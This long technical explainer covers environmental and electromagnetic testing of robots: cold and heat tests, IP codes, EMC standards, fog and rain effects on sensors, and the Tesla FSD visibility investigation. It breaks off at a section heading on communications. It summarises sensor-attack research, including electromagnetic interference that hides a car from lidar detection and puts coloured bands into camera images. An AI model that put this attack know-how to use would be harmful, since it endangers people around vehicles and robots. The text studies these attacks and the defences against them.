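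Cold-test results also depend on when the testers switch the power on. The standard has two tests for equipment that produces its own heat. In test Ad, the specimen cools down before the testers power it. In test Ae, they keep it running throughout, so it stays warmer than the air around it. Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion* lists an operating range of −40 to 55 °C for the company's four-legged Vision 60, but adds that the robot cannot start from cold below −20 °C or charge below 0 °C. By those figures, a Vision 60 could pass test Ae at −30 °C and fail test Ad at the same temperature, so a buyer should ask which test the maker used. In the field, a Vision 60 that shut down at −30 °C would need warming before it could restart.

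The specimen itself must also reach the test temperature. In *A Soft Robotic Demonstration in the Stratosphere* (2026), researchers cooled soft actuators to −40 °C with dry ice and heated others to 120 °C in an oven, and checked the surface temperature of each cold sample before its run. A heavy robot takes far longer to cool through than such a small part. Chamber fans can distort a heat test because moving air cools motors better than the still air of a closed warehouse. The 2025 cold standard includes guidance on air speed, according to iTeh Standards' *Environmental testing*.

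### How to read an IP code

IEC 60529 defines the IP code, a rating of how well an enclosure keeps out solid objects and water. Sulerr's *IP Ratings (IEC 60529)*, an online reference for electricians, gives these levels:

| Digit | First digit: solids | Second digit: water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No protection | No protection |
| 1 | Objects of 50 mm or more | Dripping water |
| 2 | Objects of 12.5 mm or more | Dripping water at a 15° tilt |
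| 3 | Objects of 2.5 mm or more | Spray |
| 4 | Objects of 1 mm or more | Splashes |
| 5 | Dust-protected | Jets |
| 6 | Dust-tight | Powerful jets |
| 7 | – | Temporary immersion |
| 8 | – | Continuous immersion |
| 9 | – | Hot high-pressure jets |

Boston Dynamics rates its four-legged Spot at IP54, which means that splashes do no harm and that any dust that enters is not enough to interfere with operation. The Vision 60 is rated IP67, which means that it is dust-tight and can withstand a short immersion. A second digit of 7 or 8 covers immersion but does not imply resistance to water jets, which press on a seal differently from still water. A maker that has tested for both gives both codes, such as IP66/IP67. A robot that will be hosed down needs a second digit of 5, 6 or 9.

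An IP code describes only the enclosure. An IP67 rating can establish that harmful amounts of water stay out, but not that a robot keeps its footing in snow or that its lidar works in rain. It also doesn't cover condensation, or a joint seal after a year of wear. ANYbotics nevertheless writes that the IP67 rating of its inspection robot ANYmal "ensures full functionality" in heavy rain and snow.

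### Sand, dust and ice under MIL-STD-810

MIL-STD-810 is the US Department of Defense's collection of environmental test methods. It describes how to tailor tests to the conditions that equipment will meet in service. ANSI's *MIL-STD-810H(1)*, the catalogue entry for the current version, states that the document "does not impose design or test specifications". The common advertising claim that a product "meets" the standard therefore means little unless the maker also states the test method, level, duration and failure criteria.

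Method 510 covers blowing dust (particles smaller than 150 micrometres) and blowing sand (150 to 850 micrometres). Applied Technical Services, a test laboratory, describes the dust procedure as six hours of exposure at air speeds of 1.5 to 10 metres per second. Fine dust tends to reach bearings and filters, while sand wears away surfaces and seals. CP North America recommends doing humidity and salt fog tests first, because sand and dust can damage the specimen. The US Army Developmental Test Command has published outdoor procedures for equipment too large for a chamber.

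Method 521 covers how icing and freezing rain affect equipment's operation and how well any de-icing system works, so it comes closer to measuring performance than an IP test does. Testers could measure how far a robot's iced joint still turns, or how much thrust an iced propeller produces.

### Running the real workload in the chamber

Many chamber tests check a product's function only before and after exposure. The French laboratory LNE offers both such checks and continuous monitoring in its *Climatic tests*. A robot that slows down at 45 °C and recovers at 20 °C would pass a before-and-after check. Testing parts separately misses other failures. A battery, a motor and a computer may each pass at −20 °C, but in the assembled robot, stiff grease can make the motor draw so much current that the cold, weakened battery's voltage drops and the computer restarts.

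Heat can also disrupt control by slowing the robot's computer. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to October 2026, describes how a hot processor may slow itself down, which leaves the controller acting on older observations. The delivery robot would then need a longer distance to stop, even with no fault in its brakes or sensors. The problem is worse for AI models that plan many movements at once. In one test that the review cites, Cosmos Policy took 0.95 seconds to compute 50 steps, which the robot then executed over two seconds, so the last step relied on an observation almost three seconds old. At half the processing speed, that observation would be almost four seconds old.

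An idle robot in a hot chamber shows none of this, because its processor and motors produce little heat. Wang and colleagues' review recommends running a representative workload during thermal-vacuum tests, in which engineers heat and cool spacecraft equipment in an airless chamber, and recording temperature, power, sustained delay and behaviour on the task. Equipment in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation and through its mountings, so the mountings in the test must match those in flight. The same measurements suit a warehouse robot in a hot room. The main obstacle is chamber size. *Testing laboratory for environmental and external influences* describes a chamber at IFA, a German institute for workplace safety, that reaches −40 to 90 °C but measures only about 3 by 3.2 metres. A walking robot would need a treadmill there, though a small arm could do its normal job.

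Radiation should be tested in the same way. It gradually degrades electronics, and single particles can also flip bits in a working computer. Boston Dynamics has tested how much ionising radiation Spot can absorb and still work, since customers use it in nuclear plants. But a robot that still moves may be computing wrong answers. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which protons striking a neural-network processor caused both interruptions and silent errors in its output. They recommend measuring a chip's faults under irradiation, then injecting similar faults while the robot performs its task. Testers should also report every intervention by the supervising software. Their review compares eight combinations of model and hardware and finds no reported thermal-vacuum or radiation test for any of them. It classes environmental tests as "configuration-specific, not task assurance".

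### Unitree's walk at −47.4 °C

In February 2026, Unitree publicised a G1 humanoid's walk across a snowfield in the Altay region of north-western China. The robot took over 130,000 steps at temperatures down to −47.4 °C and traced a Winter Olympics emblem 186 metres long and 100 metres wide. According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 trudges through ice and snow at -47.4 °C*, the robot completed the walk autonomously, "in one go" and without failure. *China’s humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps* (Ngo, 2026) attributes the claim of a world first to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV.

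Unitree had modified the G1 with a thermal jacket, battery insulation, plastic joint covers and film around its lower legs. The walk shows that a G1 prepared in this way can keep its balance on snow for a long time in very cold air. This improves on Cassie's hour at −22 °C. But the air temperature is a poor guide to the temperature of the motors and batteries, because the motors produce heat and the jacket retains it. In the races, the G1's usual problem was overheating. Satellite positioning, accurate to about 10 cm, also helped the robot navigate the open field.

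Someone must have changed the G1's batteries several times during the 130,000-step walk described as "in one go", unless each battery lasted far longer than usual. A G1 battery normally lasts about two hours, and the robot would have to take 18 steps a second to finish in that time. At three steps a second, the walk would take about 12 hours and six batteries, or more if the cold shortened their life. Neither heise online nor Ngo reports the number of battery changes or whether the replacements came from a warm place. Asia Business Daily's *Successful 130,000-step autonomous walk on a -47.4-degree snowfield* gives the distance as about 100 km, which implies steps of 77 cm from a robot 1.27 metres tall.

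If every step were an independent trial, 130,000 steps without a fall would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fall at about 1 in 43,000 per step. But the steps are not independent, because one robot took them all in the same place with the same preparation. The whole walk counts as one successful trial, and a G1 that failed 95% of such walks would still have a 5% chance of completing it. A company also chooses which attempts to publicise, and neither article mentions any that failed.

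To find out how much the jacket and insulation contribute, a controlled test would begin by cooling a standard G1 in stages until it failed. The testers would cool each robot for a fixed number of hours, include cold starts, and log the temperature of every joint and battery. They would repeat the walk with several robots, run the same course in mild weather as a baseline, and publish every fall, battery change and human intervention.

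## Electromagnetic interference

Electromagnetic interference is unwanted electrical energy that disturbs a device, such as a pulse from a nearby motor switching off or the signal of a hand-held radio. Engineers use an emissions test to measure how much energy a robot gives off, and an immunity test to check whether it keeps working while exposed to a specified disturbance. Toyota's *Electromagnetic Waves Could Cause Machinery to Malfunction. EMC Experiment* describes a space station robot that easily passed its emissions test but at first failed the immunity test.

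### How interference gets into a robot

Any conductor can act as an antenna. A changing electromagnetic field induces a small voltage in a cable or a circuit board's copper tracks, and that voltage adds to the real signal. The effect is strongest at the conductor's resonant frequencies, which depend on its length and shape. A robot contains many cables, so it is sensitive at many frequencies, and these can shift as an arm bends. Interference also travels along power and network cables, and it can enter through the robot's own radio antennas, as satellite navigation jamming does.

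The strength of a transmitter's field is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a radio 20 cm from a robot's cable can produce a field there about ten times as strong as it would from 2 metres.

Once inside the electronics, the extra voltage can corrupt a reading. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of interference with lidar, reports that a temperature sensor's reading swung between −200 and 150 °C when it should have been about 40 °C. A pulse on a supply line can also pull the voltage low enough to restart a controller, which may make a walking robot fall.

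Interference can even move a motor by corrupting the output of its encoder, the sensor that tells the controller how far the shaft has turned. Jin and colleagues found they could do this to an encoder in a lidar, and many robot joints also have encoders. If interference added 2° to a joint's reported angle, the controller would stop the joint 2° short of its target, and the log would show it on target.

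### Inside the test chamber

The IEC 61000-4 series has a separate part for each kind of disturbance. For static discharge, testers apply sparks to the robot like those from a person who has walked across a carpet. For fast bursts, they add trains of very short pulses to its power and signal cables, like those produced when a relay switches off a motor on the same supply.

Radiated fields take longer to test. IEC 61000-4-3 (IEC, 2010; revised 2020) sets out the procedure. Testers work in a shielded room, partly because radio laws prohibit such strong transmissions in the open. Absorbent material on the walls reduces reflections. Before the robot goes in, the testers measure the field at 16 points across a vertical area, usually 1.5 metres square. At least 12 of the readings must lie within 6 decibels of each other, a factor of two in field strength.

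Testers then place the robot in that area, preferably 3 metres from the antenna, and choose a field strength. The standard levels are 1, 3, 10 and 30 volts per metre. They start at the lowest frequency and raise it by no more than 1% at a time. They pause at each step for at least half a second, or longer if the robot needs more time to act and respond. They normally repeat the sweep for each side of the robot, with the antenna vertical and then horizontal.

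### What counts as a pass

The IEC recommends four classes of result, usually listed in test reports as criteria A to D. Under A, the robot performs normally throughout. Under B, it degrades or stops working but recovers by itself when the disturbance ends. Under C, it recovers only if someone intervenes, for example by restarting it. Under D, it is permanently damaged or loses data.

Mecademic's *Meca500 R3 EMC test results* shows how a maker of small robot arms applies them:

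| Disturbance | Level applied | Minimum criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Static discharge (IEC 61000-4-2) | 4 kV by contact, 8 kV through air | B |
| Radiated field (IEC 61000-4-3) | 10 V/m at lower frequencies, 3 or 1 V/m at higher ones | A |
| Fast bursts (IEC 61000-4-4) | 2 kV on power cables, 1 kV on signal cables | B |
| Surges (IEC 61000-4-5) | Up to 2 kV on power cables | B |
| Voltage dips and interruptions (IEC 61000-4-11) | From one lost cycle to five seconds without power | B for one lost cycle, C for the rest |

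The arm passed every test, but the table does not show which criterion it met. The static discharges may have had no effect on the arm, or it may have stopped and resumed.

The maker, the buyer or whoever requests the test defines normal performance, and the definition may require only that the motors turn and the cameras send pictures.

Criterion B suits a printer better than a robot. China's immunity standard for service robots, *GB/T 37283-2019* (Standardization Administration of the PRC, 2019), allows performance to degrade during the test as long as the robot afterwards works as intended without help and has kept its stored data. An arm that swung wide for half a second and then resumed its work could meet that criterion, even if a person had been standing in the way. So could a delivery robot that received false wheel data and continued with a wrong position estimate, unless someone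 checked that estimate.

Safety functions need a stricter definition. An emergency stop should be judged by whether a person can still stop the robot during the disturbance. IFA tests industrial equipment with safety functions against a separate standard, IEC 61000-6-7.

The criteria work least well for learned systems, because a slightly corrupted image may change what the robot does without triggering a fault. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used interference to add translucent bands of colour to a camera's images. No data packets were lost, so a check for missing data would not have detected the interference.

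The team recorded 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without interference, and ran six object detection programs on the images. One program's recall, the share of real objects it found, fell from 72% to 51%, while another's fell only from 74.2% to 73.5%. A third program's recall fell from 75% to 56%, but a larger share of its detections were correct, so a monitor that tracked only false detections would have recorded an improvement. The interference source was very close to an exposed cable, and a well-shielded robot camera might resist interference much better.

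All six programs would have met criterion A if the maker had defined normal performance as an uninterrupted video stream. The programs differed so much that an immunity result, like a thermal one, applies only to the software tested.

### Standing still or doing a job

IEC 61000-4-3 calls for testing under "normal operating conditions" with the equipment fully exercised. The Chinese standard defines this narrowly for mobile robots. Testers run the robot at its typical speed, or at 60 to 80% of its maximum, while an insulating support holds it off the floor. The motors and electronics run, but the wheels bear no weight and the robot does not have to navigate.

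Emissions tests now come closer to real work. The 2024 edition of CISPR 11, the international emissions standard for industrial equipment, added operating modes for robots, according to IEC's *CISPR 11:2024* (2024). The standard requires loads and modes representative of normal use, as In Compliance Magazine's *CISPR 11* (2010, since updated) explains. As the standards are written, a mobile service robot may therefore do more realistic work during emissions tests than during immunity tests.

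Published results often leave out what the robot was doing during the test. Force Technology, a testing company, tested ABB's largest robot, an arm that can lift 800 kg, in a chamber 18 metres long and 8 metres wide. The company reports that the arm passed every test, but doesn't say whether the arm was moving or carrying a load.

Murata's *Common Technology* describes a chamber in which the company, a supplier to carmakers, tests whole vehicles while they drive and charge. *Looking towards 6G*, from Rohde & Schwarz, another supplier, advertises software that automates laboratory tests of realistic driving scenarios.

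Time is one obstacle to doing the same with robots. A sweep from 80 to 1,000 MHz in 1% steps has about 255 frequencies. Repeating it for four sides and two antenna positions requires 2,040 pauses. At half a second each, the pauses take 17 minutes. If the robot needs 30 seconds to pick up and place an object, they take 17 hours and allow only one attempt under each condition. Thirty attempts under each would take three weeks of continuous testing.

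A shorter plan would use a fast sweep to find the frequencies that disturb at least one sensor, then repeat the full task only at those frequencies. To catch silent failures, testers would have to compare sensor readings with known true values during the sweep. Because they can switch a field on and off instantly, they can interleave runs with and without it.

### PhantomLiDAR

Most earlier attacks on lidar used lasers, which have to hit the light detector. Jin and colleagues directed electromagnetic interference at the electronics instead. They tested five commercial lidars, three that rotate and two that steer their beams with tiny mirrors, and classified the effects by how far the measured points moved. They counted a shift of more than a metre as removal and a shift of less than 2 cm as no effect, because the lidar's own accuracy is no better than 2 cm.

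| Effect | Cause | Lidars affected | Likely criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points altered, by up to about 10 cm | Noise shifts the measured arrival time of an echo | Four of five | A or B |
| Points removed | Noise swamps the receiver, or false internal readings make the lidar reject its data | All five, completely on two | B |
| Lidar switched off | False readings imitate a serious motor fault | Two of five | C |
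| Points added, over 16,000 on one lidar | Injected pulses imitate echoes | Both of the two tested | A or B |

The last column is an inference from the effects, which the researchers did not grade. A timing error of less than a billionth of a second can shift a point by 10 cm, because light travels that distance and back in that time.

To find out why points disappeared, the team gradually weakened the interference. At some frequencies the points returned little by little, which fits a receiver overwhelmed by noise. At others they returned all at once, which fits an internal safety check that stopped rejecting the data. The lidar's diagnostic page supported the safety-check explanation, because it showed the impossible temperatures at the same time.

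The shutdowns also involved a safety check that turns a lidar off when it rotates too slowly, because a laser that stops turning could injure someone's eyes. During the interference, one lidar set to rotate 600 times a minute falsely reported a speed of 19 and switched itself off, as designed. It stayed off after the interference ended, until someone restarted it.

Outdoors, the researchers tried to hide a car from a detection program that relied on one of the rotating lidars. Interference from any direction hid the car when the source was within 1.5 metres of the lidar, and the longest successful distance was 5.5 metres. They then mounted the lidar on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The car they were trying to hide went undetected in 436 of 500 frames when it drove close by, and in 167 of 200 when it stood at the roadside. But each scenario had only five runs, and successive frames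 are very similar, so the evidence is closer to ten independent trials than to 700.

Small distance errors did much less harm. When the team added random errors of up to 10 cm to a public driving dataset, all five detection programs they tried kept more than 92% of their average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections. They have not tested the attack on a commercial self-driving vehicle, whose other sensors and safety measures might compensate for the loss of its lidar.

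### Test levels and targeted attacks

Jin and colleagues write that commercial lidars undergo rigorous compatibility testing before sale. But those tests mostly simulate accidental interference, and an attacker can use signals that differ from the test signals in strength, frequency and timing.

By a rough free-space estimate, the equipment used in *PhantomLiDAR* produces a field one metre away of several times 30 volts per metre, the highest standard test level. The revised IEC 61000-4-3 covers only radio sources that are not close to the equipment being tested, while IEC 61000-4-39 covers close ones (IEC, 2020).

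An attacker can also search for the frequency that works best. The coloured bands in the camera images appeared only at one precise frequency, which a sweep in 1% steps could skip. The 2010 edition of IEC 61000-4-3 normally leaves out some frequencies, including some at which one of the lidars failed. The false lidar points formed a stable shape, such as a pedestrian, only when the researchers synchronised the interference with the lidar's scan. The standard test signal varies at a fixed rate, so increasing its strength would not reproduce these stable shapes.

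A separate standard, IEC 61000-4-36, covers intentional interference. Its second edition, IEC (2020), has an annex on failure mechanisms that includes noise and drifting values as well as outright failures.

Jin and colleagues propose three defences: metal shielding, filters that block frequencies the sensor does not need, and differential circuits, which compare two wires and cancel interference that reaches both. All three add cost and complexity. The researchers also suggest updating the standards, fitting several lidars and combining lidar with cameras. Programs that used both lidar and cameras generally handled the small distance errors better, but the researchers did not test them against removed points. Several lidars of the same model, mounted close together, could also fail at the same time.

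A robot can also try to detect the interference. Many image sensors have a strip of covered pixels that receive no light and are used to calibrate black. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these pixels to detect attacks, since a sudden rise in their values cannot come from the scene. If each disturbed row of pixels has a probability q of staying below the detection threshold, and rows are independent, the chance of missing all r disturbed rows is q^r. With q = 0.9 and 50 rows, that is about 0.5%.

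In the best reported case, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were both 2.7%. If that false alarm rate applied to every frame, a camera taking 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, so a robot would need to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. The method needs no new hardware. Testers could log the same pixels during an immunity test to detect when a disturbance reached the camera, even if the robot reported no fault.

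## Darkness, glare, fog, rain and dirty lenses

On a foggy night, a robot's sensors can pick up almost nothing useful even when its motors and electronics work perfectly. Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras all detect electromagnetic waves, but at very different wavelengths, and only lidar and radar send out their own. These differences explain most of how light and weather affect each sensor.

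### Cameras in the dark and facing the sun

Each pixel of a camera collects photons, which arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average has noise of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. Going from a room at 300 lux to a street at 1 lux cuts N by a factor of 300 and the ratio by a factor of about 17. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 cm during an exposure of one thirtieth of a second. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise.

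Low sun causes the opposite problem. Pixels that face the sun saturate and record plain white, and if the camera shortens its exposure to prevent this, shaded areas turn black. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and spreads across the whole picture. If an object has brightness B₁ and its background B₂, scattered light of brightness S changes the contrast between them from (B₁ − B₂)/B₂ to

C = (B₁ − B₂)/(B₂ + S)

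When S is four times B₂, only a fifth of the contrast remains. A dusty lens scatters much more sunlight into the picture than a clean one. A robot that copes with a dusty lens in the shade and a clean lens in the sun may therefore still fail with a dusty lens in the sun.

### How fog weakens a lidar signal

Each metre of uniform fog scatters the same fraction of a light beam out of its path. The share that remains after a distance R is exp(−βR), where β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5% of the beam remains. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V.

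A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its light that gets through is exp(−2βR), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and R is the distance to the object. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, so for an object 30 metres away the share is exp(−3.6), or about 2.7%.

An echo weakens with distance even in clear air. If the object fills the beam, the returned power is proportional to exp(−2βR)/R². The last column below uses this formula for a lidar that can just detect a certain object at 100 metres in clear air.

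| Visibility | Laser light that survives 30 m and back | Camera contrast left at 30 m in daylight | Lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 84% | 91% | 79 m |
| 200 m | 41% | 64% | 48 m |
| 100 m | 17% | 41% | 35 m |
| 50 m | 2.7% | 17% | 24 m |
| 20 m | 0.01% | 1.1% | 13 m |

The table assumes that fog scatters near-infrared laser light about as strongly as visible light, which is reasonable because most fog droplets are larger than either wavelength. The camera loses less because daylight reflected from the object crosses the fog only once. The two middle columns do not show which sensor would detect the object first, because that also depends on the weakest signal each can use.

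A stronger laser helps little in poor visibility. Ten times the power would extend this lidar's range from 100 to 316 metres in clear air, but only from 24 to 36 metres when visibility is 50 metres.

Fog also reflects lidar pulses back to the sensor. If fog 3 metres away and an object 30 metres away were equally reflective, the fog's echo would be about 2,500 times stronger: 100 times because the fog is closer, and a further 25 times or so because the pulse passes through less fog. Droplets reflect very little light, but this difference can still make their echo stronger than the object's. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo from each pulse may then show a false obstacle just in front of the robot and miss the real one. Recording several echoes per pulse reduces this problem if the real object's echo is still strong enough to detect.

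### Rain and dirt

Rain usually scatters much less light than fog, because large drops have less surface area for the same amount of water. One-millimetre drops block only about a hundredth as much light as the same mass of water in 10-micrometre droplets. Rain often does more harm on surfaces than in the air. Drops on a lens bend light and distort the picture. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, reflecting laser pulses and headlight beams away from the vehicle, which makes lane markings harder to detect.

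Dirt on a lidar's window weakens each pulse twice, on the way out and on the way back. If a film of dirt lets through 70% of the light, only 49% of the signal remains. In clear air, the lidar's range is proportional to the share of light the film lets through, so a 100-metre lidar becomes a 70-metre one. A robot may miss the change because the lidar still reports nearby objects correctly. Testers can detect it by placing targets near the edge of the lidar's normal range and comparing results with a clean window and with a film of known transparency.

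### Radar and thermal cameras

Car radar typically uses wavelengths of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and cause some signal loss and stray echoes. The long wavelength also limits detail. An antenna 10 cm wide has a beam about 2 metres across at a distance of 50 metres, so the radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. Many driver assistance systems also ignore some stationary radar echoes, because signs, bridges and drain covers produce them constantly. These systems may miss a stopped lorry in fog even if they would detect a slow one.

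Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature. They work in complete darkness, but a pedestrian can almost disappear from the image on a hot day when the road is as warm as skin or clothing. Dense fog blocks this radiation because many of its droplets are about as large as the wavelength. Ordinary glass also blocks it, so a thermal camera cannot work behind a windscreen and needs its own protection from dirt and rain.

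| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise or motion blur | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Low sun | White areas, lower contrast | More noise, especially facing the sun | No effect | Warm surfaces can hide people |
| Dense fog | Lower contrast with distance | Much shorter range, false echoes | Little effect | Shorter range |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens, reflections | Weaker and false echoes | Some loss and stray echoes | Drops on the lens, lower contrast |
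| Dirt | Blur or hidden areas | Shorter range | Little effect if dry, more if wet | Blur or hidden areas |

### When a second sensor helps

Lidar can compensate for a camera in the dark, but it is a poor backup in fog, which weakens both. Average failure rates don't show this. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles in clear air and 60% in fog, and that 5% of obstacles appear in fog. Each sensor then misses about 4% overall. If their misses are independent within each condition, both sensors will miss the same obstacle 1.8% of the time, almost always in fog. That is over 11 times the 0.16% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, which would be correct only if their failures were unrelated.

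The benefit of a second sensor also depends on what the software does when the two disagree. In the same fog, a robot that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses 36% of obstacles, while one that brakes only when both do misses 84%. However, the first robot also brakes needlessly more often. If each sensor independently reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1% of scenes, the first robot brakes needlessly in about 2% of scenes and the second in 0.01%. Tests should therefore include empty scenes as well as obstacles, and record each sensor's detections separately.

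### Reading a chart in light and darkness

ASTM E2566 tests how much detail an operator can make out through a robot's camera. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) shows the test's targets, which resemble an optician's chart. Every target has five nested rings, each with one gap. The gaps measure 38, 13, 5, 2.5 and 1.3 mm, and the operator has to identify which way each one points. A full test has 30 repetitions.

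The results convert easily into distances, which are more useful to a buyer than a statement that the camera "works at night". A person with normal vision can just make out a gap of about 1.8 mm from 6 metres away, so a robot that can make out nothing smaller than a 5 mm gap at that distance has 35% of human acuity. If the same robot can make out nothing smaller than a 13 mm gap in the dark, it would have to approach to about 2.3 metres to make out the 5 mm gap.

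A related draft test for drone cameras has three light levels: below 1 lux, at least 300 lux and at least 1,000 lux. The drone hovers while its pilot reads 20 targets at several distances. Each target has a line of five rings, for a maximum score of 100. The pilot has to say which of eight directions the gap in each ring faces, so a guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right. To discourage guessing, a wrong answer cancels the whole line for that target. A pilot who has read four rings and guesses the fifth loses 3.4 rings on average, but a wrong guess at the first ring carries no penalty because the pilot has not yet scored on that line.

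Thermal cameras need a different target because printed rings may be the same temperature as the paper around them. Jacoff describes one version, a plate with a hand warmer behind it and holes at seven of eight positions around a circle. The operator has to find the position with no hole.

These tests leave out glare. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, far above the 1,000 lux that counts as daylight on the form, and the procedure does not place a bright light in front of the camera. The score also depends on both the camera and the person reading its pictures, so it does not predict what an AI system would detect. For an autonomous robot, testers could replace the rings with the objects the robot must avoid and measure the distance at which it first detects each one, at the same three light levels.

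### Fog and rain in a chamber

Tests in natural fog are hard to schedule, and the fog's density changes from minute to minute, so some laboratories make their own. Cerema, a French public agency, has a chamber that can produce both fog and rain. In a fog chamber, nozzles spray fine droplets into the air, and an instrument measures how much of a light beam crosses a known distance. If 55% of the beam remains after 10 metres, the visibility is about 50 metres.

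Small changes in fog density strongly affect how much laser light returns. For an object 30 metres away, 1.1% of the light returns when visibility is 40 metres and 5% when it is 60 metres. A test report that gives the visibility as "50 metres, plus or minus 10" therefore covers a more than fourfold range of signal strength. Droplets also settle and merge during a run, so testers need to record visibility continuously and match each detection to the value at that moment.

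A short chamber with thick fog makes long-range detection look easier than it is. The share of light lost depends only on the product of β and R, so it is the same for an object 30 metres away at 50 metres' visibility as for one 60 metres away at 100 metres' visibility. But the nearer object appears twice as large in a camera image and returns four times as much laser light. The chamber's walls also reflect radar, which may create echoes that would not occur on an open road.

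Artificial rain may fall too slowly under a low ceiling, because large drops need several metres of fall to approach their natural speed. Rainfall in millimetres per hour equals the amount of water in the air multiplied by the speed at which it falls, so at half the natural speed, the same rainfall puts twice as much water between the sensor and the object. Testers should therefore report drop size and speed along with the rainfall.

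Adding fog to camera images digitally avoids these difficulties but leaves out much of the physics. In trials of a real robot arm, *SGMR* (2026) added digital fog to images from only one of the arm's two cameras, and the fog pattern did not change from frame to frame.

### Braking tests at night and in the rain

A chamber is usually too short for a car at normal speed, so testers use a closed track. The car approaches a soft dummy of a pedestrian or another vehicle at a set speed. Instruments record when the car warns the driver, when it brakes and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. The testers repeat the run in daylight and darkness, on dry and wet surfaces, and at several speeds.

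The stopping-distance formula given earlier shows why tests should combine these conditions. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h detects a pedestrian at 60 metres by day and at 25 metres by night. It needs half a second to start braking, then slows at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one.

| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Distance available | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
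| Day, dry | 26 m | 60 m | No impact |
| Day, wet | 36 m | 60 m | No impact |
| Night, dry | 26 m | 25 m | 12 km/h |
| Night, wet | 36 m | 25 m | 38 km/h |

A wet road makes no difference to the outcome during the day but makes the collision at night far more serious. A report that counted only collisions would give the wet and dry night tests the same result.

Testers can simulate rain with sprinklers above the track or with a spray aimed at the windscreen or sensor cover. Sprinklers wet the road and put drops in the air, so they affect grip as well as the sensors. The spray leaves the road dry and isolates the effect on the sensors, so a car that avoids a dummy in this test may still fail to stop in time on a wet road.

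At night, the test result can depend on the dummy's clothing. Under the same headlights, a dummy in fabric that reflects 5% of the light is a tenth as bright as one in fabric that reflects 50%. Testers therefore need to state the dummy's reflectance, the headlight setting and the light level where the dummy stands. They also need many runs, even though track time is expensive. After five runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision probability is still 45%, and that bound applies only to the speed, dummy and light level tested.

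### The Tesla visibility investigation

Field incidents can raise questions for such tests to answer. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four collisions in poor visibility. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华社), gives these figures and also covers a separate investigation into traffic violations. Both investigations concern "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it.

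By July 2026, the visibility case had grown to cover about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. It had also become an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells a report by the news site Electrek, the crashes occurred when sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. One request covers an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and the test records behind it.

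The investigation still appears to be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article dated 5 December 2026, described it as current and reported no outcome. The article does not say whether Tesla handed over the document.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. According to 试驾备忘录, its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that conflicting data from different sensors are more dangerous than relying on one type. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle does stop needlessly more often, but removing radar also removes the sensor that fog affects least. 快科技 reports that Musk later acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

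Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million does not give a useful estimate of risk, because it leaves out how far the cars drove in poor visibility with FSD switched on and how often unassisted drivers crash in the same conditions. The crashes also do not show that radar would have detected the obstacles in time.

A track test could address that last point. Testers would fit a radar that records data but does not control the brakes, then drive the car towards the same targets in clear air, low sun, dust and several measured densities of fog. They would compare the distances at which the cameras and the radar first detected each target. Drives on ordinary roads would show how many false alarms the radar added.

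The driver also needs testing, because the driver is FSD's fallback and may be looking through the same fog. In 2024 Tesla changed FSD's degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed the sound, and NHTSA is examining the change. Testers could measure how quickly drivers take over with each version of the warning. They would also have to specify the FSD version, because version 15, released in November 2026, changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather.

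## Lost and delayed communications

A robot whose sensors and motors work can still fail because of its network. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (ASTM F3243, 2021) covers driverless industrial vehicles, which use networks for off-board control, job scheduling, coordination with other equipment and cloud computing. Other robots download maps, send video to a remote driver or ask a person for help when they are unsure. A warehouse robot that loses contact with its scheduler may still finish its current delivery, but a remotely driven robot that loses its connection no longer receives its driver's commands.

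### What each network fault does

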